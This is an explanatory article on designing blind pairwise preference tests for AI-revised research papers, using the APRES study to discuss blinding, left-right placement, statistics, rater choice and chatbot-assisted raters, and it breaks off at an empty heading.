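# Using blind pairwise human preference tests to judge AI-revised research papers

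## What a blind preference test is, and the study used as the main example

A blind pairwise preference test shows which of two versions of something people think is better. Participants see both versions together, without being told where each came from, and choose one. Drinks companies have long compared recipes this way, and developers of large language models (AI systems that read and write text) compare their models' answers the same way. Researchers now also use the test on scientific papers. An AI system edits a paper, and readers choose between the original and the edited version without knowing which is which. If most of them choose the edited version, the researchers conclude that the system improves papers.

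That conclusion may be right, but it depends on several small decisions about which papers to include and how to add up the answers, and readers can't tell from a percentage what those decisions were.

### The test, step by step

The organisers first decide what kind of paper they want to learn about, such as submissions to one conference in one year. They then draw a sample, ideally at random and before anyone has seen what the AI system does to the papers. The choice of papers limits what the result can mean. Badly written papers leave an editor more to fix than polished ones, so a preference for the AI's revisions of bad papers may not carry over to good ones.

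The AI system then edits every paper in the sample. The *original* is the paper as its authors wrote it, and the *revised version* is the edited paper. The test has to include every revised version, even the bad ones. If the organiser generates five versions of each paper and keeps the one they like best, the results will reflect the organiser's taste as well as the system's editing.

A *pair* is the original and revised versions of one paper, shown together. The organisers format both versions alike so that readers don't choose one for its typesetting rather than its writing. They also remove anything that reveals which version the AI system edited, which makes the comparison *blind*. A computer randomly chooses which version goes on the left. Some people favour whichever version they read first, and the random order makes this bias help originals about as often as revised versions.

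A *rater* is a person who compares the two texts in a pair and says which is better, and each such choice is a *vote*. Several raters usually judge the same pair because people disagree about prose. The organisers also have to choose the question, since the same person can give different answers to "which is easier to follow?" and "which is the better paper?", and decide whether a rater may answer that neither is better.

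The last step is to add up the votes, and there are two common ways to do it. The *vote share* is the percentage of all votes that went to the revised version. The *majority share* is the percentage of pairs in which most raters chose the revised version. The two can differ a lot. For example, if three raters judge each of 100 pairs, and two of the three pick the revised version in every pair, the vote share is 67% and the majority share is 100%.

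### Why people compare the two versions and do not score them

People use rating scales differently, so a text that one person scores 7 out of ten might get a 5 from another. This is the problem with the obvious alternative to a preference test, which is to have people score every text and see whether the revised versions score higher. Academic reviewing offers plenty of evidence of it. In 2016 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asked reviewers to give a score of 3 or better to the top 30% of papers. Nearly 60% of reviews contained such a score, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

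Scores also seem to mean different things in different research communities. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) grouped 50,289 papers from ICLR, another big machine learning conference, by topic. Among papers with an average score of about 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. These are the extremes; in 2026, the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points. The data don't show whether some communities score more harshly or whether the people making the decisions had good reasons, beyond the score, to treat topics differently.

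*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that scoring takes careful training, and that even a trained participant may use the scale differently on another day.

A pairwise comparison avoids most of the problems of scoring each text separately. A harsh rater is harsh on both texts, so raters don't need a shared scale. Each paper also serves as its own control, because the original and revised versions have the same topic, experiments and results and differ only in the edits. This holds only if the edits left the content alone, so a separate *fidelity check* must compare the claims, numbers and methods in the two texts. If one group instead read the originals of some papers and another group read revised versions of other papers, differences between the papers would swamp the effect of the editing unless the sample were very large.

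Some experiments support comparing over scoring, though on tasks very different from reading papers. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants were randomly assigned either to give a number for each item or to pick which of two items had the larger number. Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted the mistakes in both groups.

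In all seven tasks, direct comparison was faster than scoring and produced fewer errors. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparison and 46% for scoring. For counting misspelled words in paragraphs, the error rates were 40% and 46%, and the median time was 144 seconds for comparison and 525 for scoring. The task closest to judging prose was evaluating advertising taglines. Taglines have no right answer, so the study measured how often people disagreed with one another. They disagreed only slightly less often when comparing (29%) than when scoring (31%). Nobody in these experiments read anything longer than a few paragraphs. It seems plausible that the benefit carries over to a ten-page paper, but that is an extrapolation.

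A pairwise vote records which version a rater prefers, but not by how much. A rater who finds the revised version slightly smoother casts the same vote as one who finds the original unreadable. Scores can show the size of the gap, and *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that some ways of combining scores beat any method that uses only the rankings implied by those scores, even when every reviewer's scale is off in an unknown way. This does not contradict Shah and colleagues, because the proof concerns rankings derived from scores, whereas their participants compared items directly. People seem to make different and fewer mistakes when they compare directly.

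Comparisons suit an original and its revised version better than ratings do. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes ratings as cheaper and easier to collect but comparisons as better for ordering close contenders, and two versions of one paper are very close. Two versions also need only one comparison per paper, while comparing every pair among four versions would take six.

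A comparison cannot show whether either version is good, because a revised version can beat a poor original and still be a poor paper. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of methods for judging computer-generated gestures, cautions that being better is not always the same as being good.

### Three statistical terms

Even if the editing made no difference, raters usually won't split exactly evenly. Researchers therefore use three terms to describe how far a result is from what chance would produce.

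The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a statistical test checks. In a preference test, the *null hypothesis of equal preference* is that each version is equally likely to get a vote, so each version's true share of votes is 50%.

The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. Suppose ten raters each judge a different pair and eight pick the revised version. Ten flips of a fair coin give a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, about 11% of the time, so the p-value is 0.11. Most researchers would call that too weak to rule out luck, since the usual cut-off is 0.05.

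A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true share. If the study were repeated many times, a stated proportion of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true share. For eight votes out of ten, a standard method gives an interval of about 44% to 97%, which includes 50% and so is consistent with the p-value.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes 25 common misreadings of these figures, two of which are important for preference tests. The first is treating the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value can't be that, because its calculation assumes the null hypothesis. The second is taking a small p-value as proof that the null hypothesis in particular is false. A small p-value means that the data fit poorly with the full set of assumptions, any of which could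 be wrong. In a preference test, raters may really prefer the revised versions, but the organisers may also have dropped awkward papers after seeing the votes, or the votes may have been less independent than the formula requires.

People also misread confidence intervals. The 95% means that, over many studies, about 95% of the intervals produced by the method would contain the true value, not that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies on how people read such results, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that confidence intervals provide.

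### APRES, an AI system that revises papers

In March 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and the University of Edinburgh described APRES, a system for revising machine learning papers. Their study is a useful example because they ran a fairly large blind test with expert raters and reported the vote counts.

APRES needs a measure of paper quality before it can edit, and Zhao and colleagues based theirs on citations. A language model proposes a rubric, which is a list of questions about a paper. A model then scores papers from 0 to 10 on each question, and the program checks how well the scores predict how often the papers were later cited. An automated search proposes and tests new rubrics for up to 200 rounds and keeps what predicts best. The papers and their reviews came from recent ICLR and NeurIPS conferences, which publish both.

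With the better models, the search reduced the average error in predicted citations to just under 2. Predicting from the human reviewers' scores gave an error of nearly 5, only slightly better than the 5.3 from guessing the average citation count for every paper. The winning rubric has more than 60 questions. Some concern the writing, such as whether the language is precise and the argument flows. Others concern the science or its prospects, such as whether the baselines are strong and whether others are likely to build on the work. Zhao and colleagues accept that citations are an imperfect measure of impact, since they also depend on timing, promotion and the size of the field.

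In the editing stage, a model revises the paper with this rubric as its target. It reads the paper and the rubric, lists the weaknesses to fix, and writes its changes as search-and-replace blocks, each with a passage copied exactly from the paper followed by its replacement. Zhao and colleagues chose this format because models tended to shorten a paper drastically when they had to rewrite it in full. The format also lets them track every change and block some of them. The software blocks edits to tables, which hold the experimental results, and they prompt the model to improve only the writing, framing and structure and to leave the data and findings alone. They say they cannot guarantee that the model always followed these instructions. The system works on text extracted from the PDF files and does not process figures. It repeats the scoring and editing for up to 120 rounds, and the rubric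 scores rose along the way.

Zhao and colleagues tried this with four models: OpenAI's o1 and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### How the raters voted

A higher rubric score shows only that a system can satisfy the rubric, so Zhao and colleagues also had people judge 364 pairs of texts. The raters were researchers and engineers experienced in machine learning who held a relevant PhD or were studying for one, and they were paid at least the local fair hourly rate. Three raters judged each pair without knowing which text was the revised version. Each chose the text they thought was higher quality and wrote a short reason.

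The raters worked from written guidelines, which Zhao and colleagues print in full. The guidelines set out four criteria adapted from NeurIPS reviewing (clarity, correctness, contribution and impact, and presentation and style) and include worked examples. In one example, a short, direct sentence beats a wordy one. In another, a simplified sentence loses to a longer one because it drops technical detail.

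| Raters (of three) who chose the revised version | Papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 174 | 47.8% |
| Two | 113 | 31.0% |
| One | 65 | 17.9% |
| None | 12 | 3.3% |
| Total | 364 | 100% |

The main result comes from the top two rows of the table, where most raters chose the revised version for 287 of the 364 papers (79%). Zhao and colleagues report that a binomial test, which compares the result with fair coin flips, rejects the null hypothesis of equal preference (p < 10⁻²²). They give a 95% confidence interval of 70.1% to 79.0% for the probability that raters prefer the revised version. Anyone can redo these calculations from the counts in the table.

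The expert raters unanimously rejected only 12 papers, but they split on 178 pairs, nearly half of the total.

### What the published account leaves out

Lists of what a human evaluation should report have existed for years. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), a guide to planning studies of language software, reproduces twenty questions from one of them, including how the researchers selected the outputs and exactly what the evaluators saw. Few studies answer all twenty. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people judged long generated texts, 22% of them by pairwise comparison. Of the 284 papers, 23% omit the number of raters, 15% omit the number of items, about half omit the guidelines, and only 9% report any statistical measure. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues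 (2026) used a language model to extract similar details from 1,603 papers and found that rater training, pay and agreement were often missing, especially where people judged the output of models.

By that standard, Zhao and colleagues did better than most, since they print their guidelines and run a statistical test. But they leave out several things a reader needs, the most basic being the number of raters. With three votes on each of 364 pairs, the 1,092 votes could have come from six people judging 182 pairs each or from 364 people judging three each. If there were only six raters, the result depends heavily on their taste. *PaperOrchestra* (2026), which describes a system that writes papers, reports a much smaller human test more clearly. In it, 11 AI researchers made 180 paired evaluations across 40 randomly sampled papers.

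Zhao and colleagues also do not explain how they arrived at 364 papers. The papers could be a random sample, or all the papers in some larger set that the system finished revising. If the system failed on difficult papers, leaving them out would make it look better.

It is unclear how much of each paper the raters read. The main text describes raters comparing two versions of a paper, but the guidelines describe two versions of an excerpt, "e.g., abstract, introduction, or a specific section". A preference between two abstracts is a much smaller finding than a preference between two papers. The study also does not report whether raters saw laid-out pages with figures or only the extracted text that the system worked on.

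The study is also somewhat inconsistent about what raters are asked. According to the main text, they choose the higher-quality version, but the guidelines tell them to focus mainly on writing and presentation and state that the scientific contribution is the same in both.

Raters could answer "neutral", though they were told to do so very sparingly. The table doesn't show these answers. It groups papers only by how many of their three raters chose the revised version. Either nobody answered "neutral", or Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they counted those answers. A paper in the "two" row might therefore have had one vote for the original or one neutral answer.

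Zhao and colleagues do not report whether they randomised the left-right order. If the revised version was always on the right, any habit of favouring the right-hand text would have counted as a preference for AI editing. They also report no check on the blinding, such as asking raters afterwards to guess which text the AI system had edited. The guidelines are titled "Evaluating AI-Revised Scientific Papers", so the raters knew what the study was about, and people who work in machine learning may well recognise a language model's prose.

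In describing the human study, Zhao and colleagues also do not name the model that produced the revised versions, although they tested four. They report the votes only as a total, whereas elsewhere they use the original conference reviewers' scores to sort papers into clear accepts, borderline papers and clear rejects, and report rubric scores for each group. They expected editing to help most where poor writing had hidden sound work, and to do little for papers whose methods did not perform well. Breaking down the votes by group could have tested that expectation directly.

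## Preparing the pairs and keeping raters blind

Even if organisers withhold the source from raters, as Zhao and colleagues did, a broken equation or a phrase that language models overuse can reveal which version the AI system edited. Organisers therefore have to remove the clues they can, and then check whether raters worked it out anyway.

### Making the two versions match

The two versions should differ only where the AI system changed the text. The surest way to do this is to edit the paper's source file and produce both versions from the same template, so that they share fonts, column widths, figures and reference list. Raters should receive both versions as the same file type, with neutral file names and no comments or tracked changes.

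Organisers often have only PDFs and must extract the text, as Zhao and colleagues did. Extraction tends to damage a paper by dropping symbols, splitting words at line ends and running captions into paragraphs. If raters compare the original PDF with a revised version in plain text, the format reveals which one was revised. If they compare two plain texts, the revised version may look better partly because the AI system repaired damage from the extraction. Organisers can prevent this by repairing the extracted original by hand before the AI system edits it.

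In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied how people with machine learning expertise judge research abstracts. They limited the study to 150 papers so that one of them could correct small leftover errors by hand, such as the word "beta" where the symbol belonged, without changing the substance.

Section headings can also reveal which version is which. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) asked eight urologists to tell human-written abstracts from AI-written ones. Journals use different headings, so the team relabelled the published abstracts to match the four headings they had asked the AI models to use. That made sense because the AI models' headings came from the instructions. But if an AI editor chooses to rename a section, the new name is part of the editing and should stay.

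A well-run test leaves author names off both versions. The names wouldn't show which version is which, but they would help a rater recognise the paper or look it up, and a rater who has read the published paper may know the original on sight. Akpinar and colleagues excluded two responses because participants recognised the paper. The risk of recognition is greater in a study like APRES, where the papers were public and the raters worked in the same field. Organisers can ask raters whether they have seen a paper before, and decide in advance to drop the votes of those who have.

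The organisers also have to decide whether the versions may differ in length, and one option is to set a limit. For *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, a study of how peer reviewers see AI-assisted writing, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the model for abstracts of about 150 words and checked that the versions matched in length and detail. Models don't always keep to a limit. Hack and colleagues asked for 230 to 250 words and told the models to check the count before answering, but 35 of the 45 abstracts still ran over. If the researchers had trimmed them by hand, the test would have measured their editing as well as the models'.

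Letting the length vary usually makes more sense for a test of editing, since cutting a wordy paragraph is part of an editor's job. The organisers should then report the word counts of both versions.

### Placing the versions on the left and right

Suppose raters have no real preference between the two versions, but in one vote out of five the rater picks whichever version is on the left. If the revised version is always on the left, it gets all of those votes and half of the others, so its vote share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. With three raters per pair, it would win the majority in about 65% of pairs. In a test with 1,092 votes, as in APRES, fair coin flips would produce a share of 60% or more less than once in a billion tries, so the organisers would report very strong evidence for a preference that raters don't have.

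The table shows what the same habit does to the vote share, with and without a real preference.

| Share that would choose the revised version without the habit | Revised version always on the left | Always on the right | On the left half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 76% | 56% | 66% |

Even with balanced placement, the habit pulls the vote share towards 50%, so a real preference of 70% shows up as 66%. The organisers can estimate how common the habit is if they record the placement of every pair. In the bottom row, the revised version's vote share is 20 percentage points higher on the left than on the right, and that difference is the share of votes that raters cast out of habit.

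The simplest way to randomise the sides is to flip a coin for each comparison. *ProReviewer* (2026), which describes a system that writes peer reviews, used this method when five experienced reviewers compared the system's reviews with those of other systems. Coin flips balance the sides over hundreds of pairs but not always over a few. With 20 pairs, one side gets the revised version at least 14 times in about one test out of nine. A 14 to 6 split would move the vote share in the top row from 50% to 54% or 46%.

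It is safer to have a computer put the revised version on the left in exactly half the comparisons and then shuffle the list. The balance should hold for each rater, so that someone with a strong habit of picking one side doesn't mostly see the revised version in the same position. It should also hold for each paper, so that different raters see the same pair both ways round. If three raters judge each paper, they can't split evenly, but the organisers can show the revised version on the left to two raters for half the papers and to one rater for the other half.

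People don't always favour what they see first. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, participants read one abstract and answered questions about it, then saw it beside two other versions and picked a favourite. They picked the one they had read first only 22% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that people penalised the version they had scrutinised. Raters who simply read two texts might behave differently, but random placement removes the need to predict how.

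The order of the pairs also needs randomising separately for each rater, because raters get tired. Hack and colleagues shuffled their 60 abstracts once and gave all eight urologists the same sequence, so any fatigue affected the same abstracts for every rater and could not average out.

### What gives the AI version away

Some clues are accidents of the process, such as asterisks left over from a model's formatting, a missing equation, or American spelling in a paper that otherwise uses British spelling. Models also sometimes add remarks such as "Here is the rewritten version:". Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with imitations by OpenAI's GPT-4, and deleted such remarks before showing anyone the texts. Organisers should remove all these clues. To help find them, a few colleagues can look at some pairs in a small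 pilot and say which version the AI system edited and how they know.

Other clues are in the prose itself. Language models overuse certain words and stock phrases, and their sentences tend to vary less in length than people's. The organisers should leave these clues in, because they are the system's work and removing them would make its editing look better than it is.

Readers are often wrong about what AI writing looks like. One participant in the study by Akpinar and colleagues blamed an AI model for the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in an abstract that a person had written. Another thought an AI-generated abstract was written by a well-educated researcher with a clear understanding of the problem.

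Even the original may contain AI-edited prose. Akpinar and colleagues avoided this by using papers from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Zhao and colleagues used conference papers from 2023 to 2025, so some authors may already have polished their text with a language model. Where they did, raters compared two AI-edited texts, which makes blinding easier but no longer tests AI revision against purely human writing.

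The instructions also affect how people read. The raters in APRES knew that the study was about AI revision, whereas Haverals and Martin did not mention AI to their blind group. Not mentioning AI seems better, because suspicion changes what readers look for. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, participants who didn't know the source looked for signs of AI, while those who knew it commented more on the evidence and results. If their ethics committee agrees, organisers can tell raters only that they are comparing versions of papers and explain the rest afterwards.

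### A test of blinding from 1996

For *Readers' evaluation of effect of peer review and editing on quality* (The Lancet, 1996), Pierie, Walvoort and Overbeke took 50 articles from the Dutch Journal of Medicine and prepared three versions of each: the submitted manuscript, the version accepted after peer review, and the version published after editing. They typed up all three to look the same.

Pierie and colleagues invited 400 of the journal's readers, 100 each from medical students, recent graduates, general practitioners and specialists, and took the first 25 from each group who agreed. Each reader judged two articles, and each article went to one person from every group. One questionnaire compared the submitted version with the accepted one, and another compared the accepted version with the published one. Readers answered on five-point scales, and the researchers counted scores of 3 to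 5 as an improvement, so the middle score counted in favour of the later version.

Peer review significantly improved results on 14 of 23 questions, including the overall score and general medical value. Editing significantly improved results on 11 of 16, with especially clear gains in style and readability. The four groups of readers generally gave similar scores.

However, the identical typescripts did not keep the readers blind, since 72% correctly identified which version was which. Pierie and colleagues thought that possible biases, including the chance that some readers had already seen the published articles, had a negligible effect on their results. Their study is still unusual in its field. Wager and Middleton's (2021) systematic review, *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals*, found surprisingly few rigorous studies of such editing, but some evidence that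 it improves papers.

### Measuring how well the blinding worked

Researchers can test blinding by asking raters which version they think the AI system edited and comparing their answers with chance, which is 50% when there are two versions. Each questionnaire in the Dutch study compared two versions, so the same benchmark applies. If all 100 readers answered, random guessing would produce a result at least as far from 50% as 72% is in fewer than one in 10,000 tries.

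A *blinding index* puts the result on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete unmasking. To calculate it, double the share of correct guesses and subtract 1:

blinding index = 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44

An index of 0.44 is what you would get if 44% of readers knew the answer for certain and the other 56% guessed at random. Half of the guessers would be right, so 72% of all answers would be correct. If 72 out of 100 answers are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers runs from about 62% to 81%, which corresponds to an index between 0.24 and 0.61.

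Raters should be able to answer "don't know". The index is then the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of all raters asked. If 50 of 100 raters are right, 20 are wrong and 30 don't know, the index is 0.30.

The index can also fall below zero when most raters guess wrong. A negative index is not a sign of good blinding, because raters who mistake the original for the AI version may still favour or penalise it for that reason.

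### When the guess follows from the vote

The index can be high even when raters can't recognise the AI's work. Suppose the two versions contain no clues about which one the AI edited, 70% of votes go to the revised version, and every rater assumes that the AI improved the paper. Each rater will then guess that the AI edited the version they preferred, so 70% of guesses will be right and the index will be 0.40. Something similar may explain part of the 72% in the Dutch study, since readers would expect the later version of an article to be better.

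Raters who think AI writes badly will guess that AI revised the version they liked less. There are hints of this in the study by Hadan and colleagues, in which 17 peer reviewers rated how much AI had contributed to abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 10. Human-written abstracts scored 4.4 on average, and abstracts that AI had paraphrased scored 2.7. The reviewers also rated the paraphrased abstracts as more honest. The sample is small, and the gap in the AI ratings was not quite significant in a direct comparison (p = 0.06), though it was in a fuller statistical model. Akpinar and colleagues likewise note that their participants may have inferred who wrote an abstract from how good it seemed.

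The best time to ask raters which version they think was AI-revised is after their last vote. If they have to guess after every pair, they will start looking for clues from the second pair onwards. By the end they will have forgotten the early pairs, so organisers can show each rater a few pairs again, with their votes, and ask for a guess and a reason. A rater who says "the equations had lost their symbols" spotted a clue, whereas one who says "it read better" probably based the guess on their vote. Asking how confident they are is less useful, because in the study by Hack and colleagues, reviewers who felt confident were no more likely to be right.

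Because each vote comes with a guess, the organisers can compare the votes of raters who guessed correctly with those of raters who guessed wrongly. The table shows three invented tests, each with 1,000 votes, 600 of them from raters who guessed correctly. In all three, the revised version gets 65% of the votes.

| Test | Vote share among correct guessers | Vote share among incorrect guessers | Pattern |
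|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 65% | Votes are unrelated to guesses |
| B | 85% | 35% | Raters tend to vote for the version they think is AI-edited |
| C | 55% | 80% | Raters tend to vote against the version they think is AI-edited |

Test A is reassuring. Test C suggests that prejudice against AI may have hidden some of the revised version's advantage. Test B is hard to interpret because raters may have favoured a version they believed was AI-edited, or may have guessed that the version they liked was the AI's.

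It is better to report vote shares separately for raters who guessed correctly and those who guessed incorrectly, and to leave the total uncorrected. Averaging the two groups' shares to correct for the guesses, which gives 60% for test B, can give a badly wrong result. If every rater guesses that the version they prefer is the revised one, then all the correct guessers voted for the revised version and all the incorrect guessers voted for the original. The average of 100% and 0% is 50%, however strong the real preference was.

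### How labels change votes

To find out whether beliefs about the source change votes, researchers have to assign the beliefs at random. Haverals and Martin did this with Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the retellings, in English translation, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which of the two passages better matched the named style. Each person judged five styles.

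One randomly chosen group of raters saw no labels and chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time. A second group saw true labels and chose it 47.8% of the time. A third group saw the labels swapped, so that the AI's passage appeared to be Queneau's, and chose it 61.5% of the time. Swapping the labels therefore raised the AI's share by 13.7 percentage points. The blind result is close to the midpoint of the two labeled results, 54.7%, so the labels seem to have moved votes by about seven points in each direction.

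That is enough to turn a modest win for the AI into a slight loss. But part of the effect may come from Queneau's reputation, because the labels named him and GPT-4. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect when they repeated the experiment with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but all the judges in that version were AI models. AI models were more biased than people in the main experiment, where 13 models chose the AI's passage 29.8% of the time with true labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. Organisers who use an *AI judge*, a language model in place of a human rater, should therefore hide the source from it as well.

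For research abstracts, by contrast, labels pushed votes toward the AI-edited version. Akpinar and colleagues showed 69 people three versions of an abstract: the original, one edited by a small language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Each participant judged three papers, and half were told the source of each version. Overall, the AI-edited version got 45% of choices and the others got 27% to 28% each. Among participants who knew the sources, the AI-edited version got 55%. Among those who didn't, the three versions did not differ significantly, and the totals imply that the AI-edited version got about a third of choices, as expected by chance.

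The overall figure of 45% therefore comes mostly from people who knew what they were choosing, and is weak evidence of whether the editing improved the text. Some participants praised the edited abstracts for combining a researcher's substance with a model's clarity, so the label may have appealed to them. A literary passage labelled "AI-generated" has no such appeal. An organiser can't assume that raters who recognise the AI version will judge it more harshly or more leniently.

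### How well researchers recognise AI-edited prose

Researchers who read one text at a time are poor at spotting AI editing. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, took the introductions of 30 articles on healthcare simulation, all from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o produce four other versions of each, ranging from a spelling and punctuation check to a new introduction based only on the title. Five researchers in the field each saw one version of every introduction and sorted it into one of five categories. They were right 19% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They did best on the heavily edited texts, at 30%, but with only 30 judgements per category, the differences between categories were not significant.

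Participants in the study by Akpinar and colleagues did little better. Those who didn't know the source identified 18 of 33 AI-edited abstracts as AI-edited, but they also said this of 15 of the 32 human-written ones. Counting only the answers "human-written" and "AI-edited" for these two kinds of abstract, 32 of 58 guesses (55%) were right, which gives a blinding index of 0.10.

Both studies used models that are now old. Hack and colleagues used three from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash), which wrote new abstracts from the body of each paper rather than editing the originals. The urologists recognised 49% of the AI-written abstracts and 62% of the human-written ones. They recognised 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts but only 40% of Claude's, and they hardly agreed with one another about which abstracts were AI-written.

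Detection software can't replace asking raters. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, three detection tools gave higher average scores to heavily edited introductions than to untouched ones, though human readers could not tell them apart. Software can therefore pick up differences that raters don't notice. It may also respond to editing in general. *Style as a Confound* (2026) studied more than 135,000 manuscripts, whose authors were mostly not native English speakers, before and after professional editing by people. It found that the editing alone can change a detector's output. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that all the detectors it tested struggled with peer reviews that people had written and AI had polished.

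Blinding may be harder in a preference test than these results suggest, because raters have both versions in view and can see exactly which sentences changed. Cheng, Akpinar and Hack and their colleagues all asked for a judgement on one text at a time. A stock phrase that looks normal on its own stands out beside the plainer sentence it replaced. The Dutch readers, who did compare versions, were right 72% of the time, although peer review had changed the content of their articles as well as the prose. Raters of AI-edited papers could score anywhere between chance and 72%, so each test needs its own check of blinding.

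## Choosing the raters, the question and the answers allowed

Blinding keeps raters from voting based on who edited the text, but their criteria still depend on how much they know about the paper, the question they are asked and the answers they can choose.

### Who can judge what

Specialists in a paper's subfield can notice that a simplified sentence has dropped an important condition, or that a bolder claim of novelty is false. But they are scarce, and they are the most likely to recognise the original. They may not notice that a passage would confuse other readers, because they can fill gaps from memory.

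Researchers from the wider field are easier to find than specialists, and they resemble the people who review for large conferences. They can say whether an argument follows and the paper explains its terms, but they often can't tell whether a technical description is right. The raters in APRES were of this kind, since machine learning is so broad that each would be an outsider to many papers in the field.

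Seniority seems to matter less than one might expect. *The effectiveness of journal peer review* (Fletcher and Fletcher, 2011) describes two North American studies in which relatively junior academics wrote the best reviews on average. At another journal, editors' opinions of their reviewers only modestly predicted how well those reviewers found flaws that researchers had planted in a manuscript. PhD students are therefore a reasonable choice, and organisers can learn more about a rater from a short trial than from a job title.

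General readers can judge whether a text is easy to follow, but not whether it meets a profession's standards. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) had an early-2024 version of GPT-4 rewrite Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged as biased. They recruited 147 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to compare the model's rewrites with those of Wikipedia editors, without labels. Participants picked the model's rewrite as more neutral about 70% of the time. Yet on average, the editors had deleted only 37% of the words that the model deleted, and the model made many changes that had nothing to do with neutrality. The researchers would have preferred a large group of Wikipedia editors as raters but thought it would be too hard to assemble.

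Authors know what they meant, so they are the best people to spot a distorted claim. But they can't judge blind, since they know their own sentences, and they may be attached to their wording. It makes sense to ask them whether the revised version is accurate and whether they would submit it, but to leave their answers out of the blind vote.

The people who built the system should not vote. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of language models as peer reviewers, had 13 people compare AI-written papers with human-written ones, and three of them were co-authors. Co-authors know which result the team hopes for, and they may recognise the system's output even without labels.

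### Reading time and pay

A ten-page machine learning paper has perhaps 7,000 words. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for an adult reading non-fiction, a rater needs about an hour to read both versions. A test with 1,092 votes, as in APRES, would take more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's full-time work. The same test with 200-word abstracts would take about 30 hours. Raters in a large test are therefore likely to read excerpts or skim, and organisers should report which.

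If raters read excerpts, the organisers should choose them by a rule, such as the introduction plus one section drawn at random. Otherwise they may pick the passages where the editing looks best. Highlighting the words that differ can save time, and using the same colour in both versions avoids revealing which is the original. But raters then compare sentences instead of reading as they normally would.

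Raters who are paid a fixed sum per pair earn more per hour by reading less. Hourly pay avoids this, and so does a fixed sum based on realistic pilot timings. Ashkinaze and colleagues paid $3.33 for ten comparisons because their pilots suggested a session of 11 minutes, or about $18 an hour. The median participant took 19 minutes, earning about $10.50 an hour. A bonus for agreeing with other raters would be worse than low pay, because it rewards people for guessing the popular answer.

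### Raters who hand the task to a chatbot

If a rater pastes both versions into a chatbot and copies its answer, the vote reflects the chatbot's preference instead of the rater's. How often this happens depends heavily on where the raters are recruited.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two websites in the summer of 2025 and recorded participants' typing, copying and pasting. They flagged participants as suspected chatbot users if they copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. This applied to 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, a 2025 review, cites a higher figure for Prolific, from a summer 2024 survey in which about a third of respondents reported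 using language models for open questions.

Choosing experts as raters does not prevent them from using AI. ICML, another large machine learning conference, rejected 497 papers in 2026 because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken rules on AI use that they had explicitly accepted (ICML, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. In its test on human reviews from 2022, the software classed none as fully AI-generated. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed about this problem for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

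Chatbot votes may systematically favour the revised versions. *LLM-REVal* found cases in which model reviewers strongly favoured AI-written papers over matched human-written ones. If human raters split evenly and chatbots always pick the revised version, its vote share rises to 54% when chatbots cast 8% of the votes, and to about 60% when they cast 21%.

Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who saw such a request for AI use, compared with four of the 50 who did not see it, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste is less useful. When they tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were one-word or irrelevant answers, and some participants seem to have disabled the blocking code. For a test of research papers, it is better to recruit identifiable researchers through universities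 or conferences than to try to stop anonymous participants from using AI.

### Attention checks and written reasons

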